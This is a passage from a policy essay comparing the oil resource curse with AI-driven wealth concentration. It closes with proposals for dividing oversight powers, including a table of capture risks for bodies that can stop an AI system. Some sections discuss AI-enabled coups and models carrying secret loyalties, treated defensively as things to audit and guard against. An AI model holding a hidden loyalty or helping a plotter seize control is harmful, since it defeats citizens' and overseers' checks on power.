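His result has an important weakness. He reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used a method that removes lasting differences between countries, such as their history and culture. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo took this objection further in 2011. They used data going back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as they grew more dependent on oil, and concluded that there was no resource curse.

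In *The big oil change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's models on the same data. They found that Haber and Menaldo's conclusion might hold for the years before the 1970s, but they also found a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. Foreign companies took much of the profit from oil until developing countries nationalised their industries in the 1970s, which gave their governments control of the money. Ranjit Lall later filled gaps in the data with statistical estimates and also found a harmful effect after nationalisation.

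*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reports that a combined analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil had a negative effect on democracy, and that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. Ross argues against the explanation that repressive governments pump more oil, because companies avoid investing in such countries, which should make oil's effect look smaller than it is. He is defending his own theory, but other researchers have replicated the main finding many times.

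Latin America is an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich countries there have on average been more democratic than their neighbours, and that the region's dictatorships were more likely to democratise if they had oil. Ross also concedes that studies disagree about what oil does to countries that are already democracies. There is good evidence that since about 1980 oil has helped dictatorships last, but much weaker evidence that it destroys democracies. By analogy, AI wealth would be more likely to entrench China's government than to end elections in the United States.

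### Norway and Oman

When Norway found oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with working courts, little corruption and a press that scrutinized officials. It put much of the oil revenue into a public fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. Voters can remove a government that misuses the fund.

Oman was an absolute monarchy when it began exporting oil in the 1960s, and its people still can't vote out the monarch. But they have gained a great deal. Child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, as public services expanded under Sultan Qaboos. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, another autocracy with similar resource income per head. There the president's small circle kept the money, and child mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

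Abundance can reach people who have no power over their rulers, but those people have little protection if the rulers decide to keep the wealth for themselves. Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to the threat of revolt, which gave the sultan a reason to win people over. An AI-equipped police force that could find and stop rebels early would weaken that reason.

Institutions may not explain all of the difference. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objects to its comparison of Norway with Congo because the two countries differ in too many other ways, and the same objection applies to Oman. Norway was also far richer before it found oil. In Ross's model, a new field producing $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per head starts at $800, but by only 0.16 if it starts at $8,000. But Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019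 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. This finding supports putting accountability in place before the money arrives.

### Where AI differs from oil

AI resembles oil in that its owners may earn enormous sums with few workers, and a government may be able to live on taxes from a handful of companies. AI could be worse for citizens in some ways. Oil states still need human soldiers, clerks and engineers, and AI could replace them. An oil state also has a reason to train its citizens, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do, because it can tax their incomes when oil prices fall or the wells run dry. A government would lose that reason if AI made human work nearly worthless.

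AI companies also differ from oil states in ways that favour citizens. Most oil states sell to foreigners, so they can prosper while their own people are poor. AI companies sell largely to businesses that need customers at home, so they have some interest in people's incomes until automated firms trade mainly with one another. Several companies compete to supply AI, and some publish models that anyone with suitable computers can run. Much of the most advanced AI comes from the United States, a rich democracy like those where Ross saw no harm from oil. But *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* notes that only about 13 per cent of the world's people live in liberal democracies, so most people would start from a position closer to Oman's than to Norway's.

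### Three reasons for optimism

Rising incomes have often gone with democracy, and Ross's equation supports this. A tenfold rise in income adds about 2.1 points to a country's democracy score, more than the 1.5 that heavy dependence on oil takes away. Unlike oil, income also remained statistically significant when he controlled for lasting differences between countries. This is strong evidence against the view that wealth without workers must end in dictatorship. However, incomes in his data mostly grew as people moved into skilled jobs, joined unions and ran businesses. AI could raise incomes while reducing all three, so we can only guess whether higher incomes alone would have the same effect.

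Cheap goods could also lower the stakes of politics. A minister who expects to live comfortably out of office has less reason to rig an election, and voters may care less about which party wins if either will keep them fed and housed. But if nearly everyone's income comes from the state, whoever controls the payments gains new power over people. A critic who loses a job today can look for another employer, but someone whose only income is a government payment has no alternative if it is cut off. The payments therefore need to be automatic and protected by independent courts.

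The most hopeful reply is that AI could help citizens watch officials. A local newspaper with two reporters can't read 50,000 pages of contracts, but an AI system could search them for inflated prices and companies owned by officials' relatives, much as AI helped the investigators of the Hugging Face attack search records too long for them to read. People without jobs would also have more time for politics. Such searches require access to the documents and an AI system whose maker has no reason to protect the officials. The government can use the same technology to read citizens' messages and predict protests, usually with more data and computing power. AI therefore helps accountability most where the law already requires officials to disclose what they do and limits what information they may collect.

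### Oversight in the wrong hands

Oversight can itself become a way to dominate people. An official who can legally halt a company's training could threaten to do so unless the company helped track the opposition. Systems that record what AI agents do also record what people ask them to do. A licensing rule can keep out a small competitor as easily as a dangerous one. Heads of state are among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, so treating the government as a neutral guardian would be a mistake.

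Limiting and dividing the overseers' powers is better than relying on one strong regulator or having no oversight. Supporters of open development can fairly argue that one strong regulator might create the concentration of power it was meant to prevent. But without any oversight, that power would remain with the companies, which citizens can't vote out.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share access to advanced systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A secret loyalty in one supplier's model would then give a plotter control of only part of the army or civil service.

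The same reasoning applies to the power to stop an AI system. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a politician or company captures any given oversight body and can dictate its decisions. The table compares four ways of deciding whether to stop a system, assuming the bodies are independent and judge correctly unless captured.

| Who can stop a system | Chance that captors can stop a safe system | Chance that captors can protect a dangerous one |
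|---|---|---|
| One body | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three bodies | 27% | 0.1% |
| Three bodies, if all agree | 0.1% | 27% |
| Three bodies, if two agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Letting any one of three bodies stop a system gives the best protection against dangerous AI but makes abuse of that power more likely. Requiring two of the three to agree reduces both risks. The advantage disappears if one president appoints and can dismiss all three, because whoever controls the president then controls every vote. Legislatures could instead let the courts, the opposition and the executive each appoint one body.

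In an emergency, any single body might order a pause of a few days, which would end unless another body confirmed it. This would let an honest body act quickly while limiting the damage a captured one could do.

The law can also limit what overseers may demand. It could let a regulator block a model that helps people build biological weapons, but not order changes to how a model answers political questions. Inspectors could see what an AI agent did, but would need a judge's permission to learn which customer it worked for. Overseers could publish their reasons for each decision, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and companies could appeal.

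Citizens have more power to obtain oversight rules while governments still need their work and taxes. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* likewise advises people to secure the goodwill of states while they still have leverage. But rules written early will contain mistakes, and a permanent agency with poorly drafted powers could be hard to remove. Legislatures could set the strongest powers to expire every few years unless renewed, while keeping the duties to disclose information and admit auditors in force.
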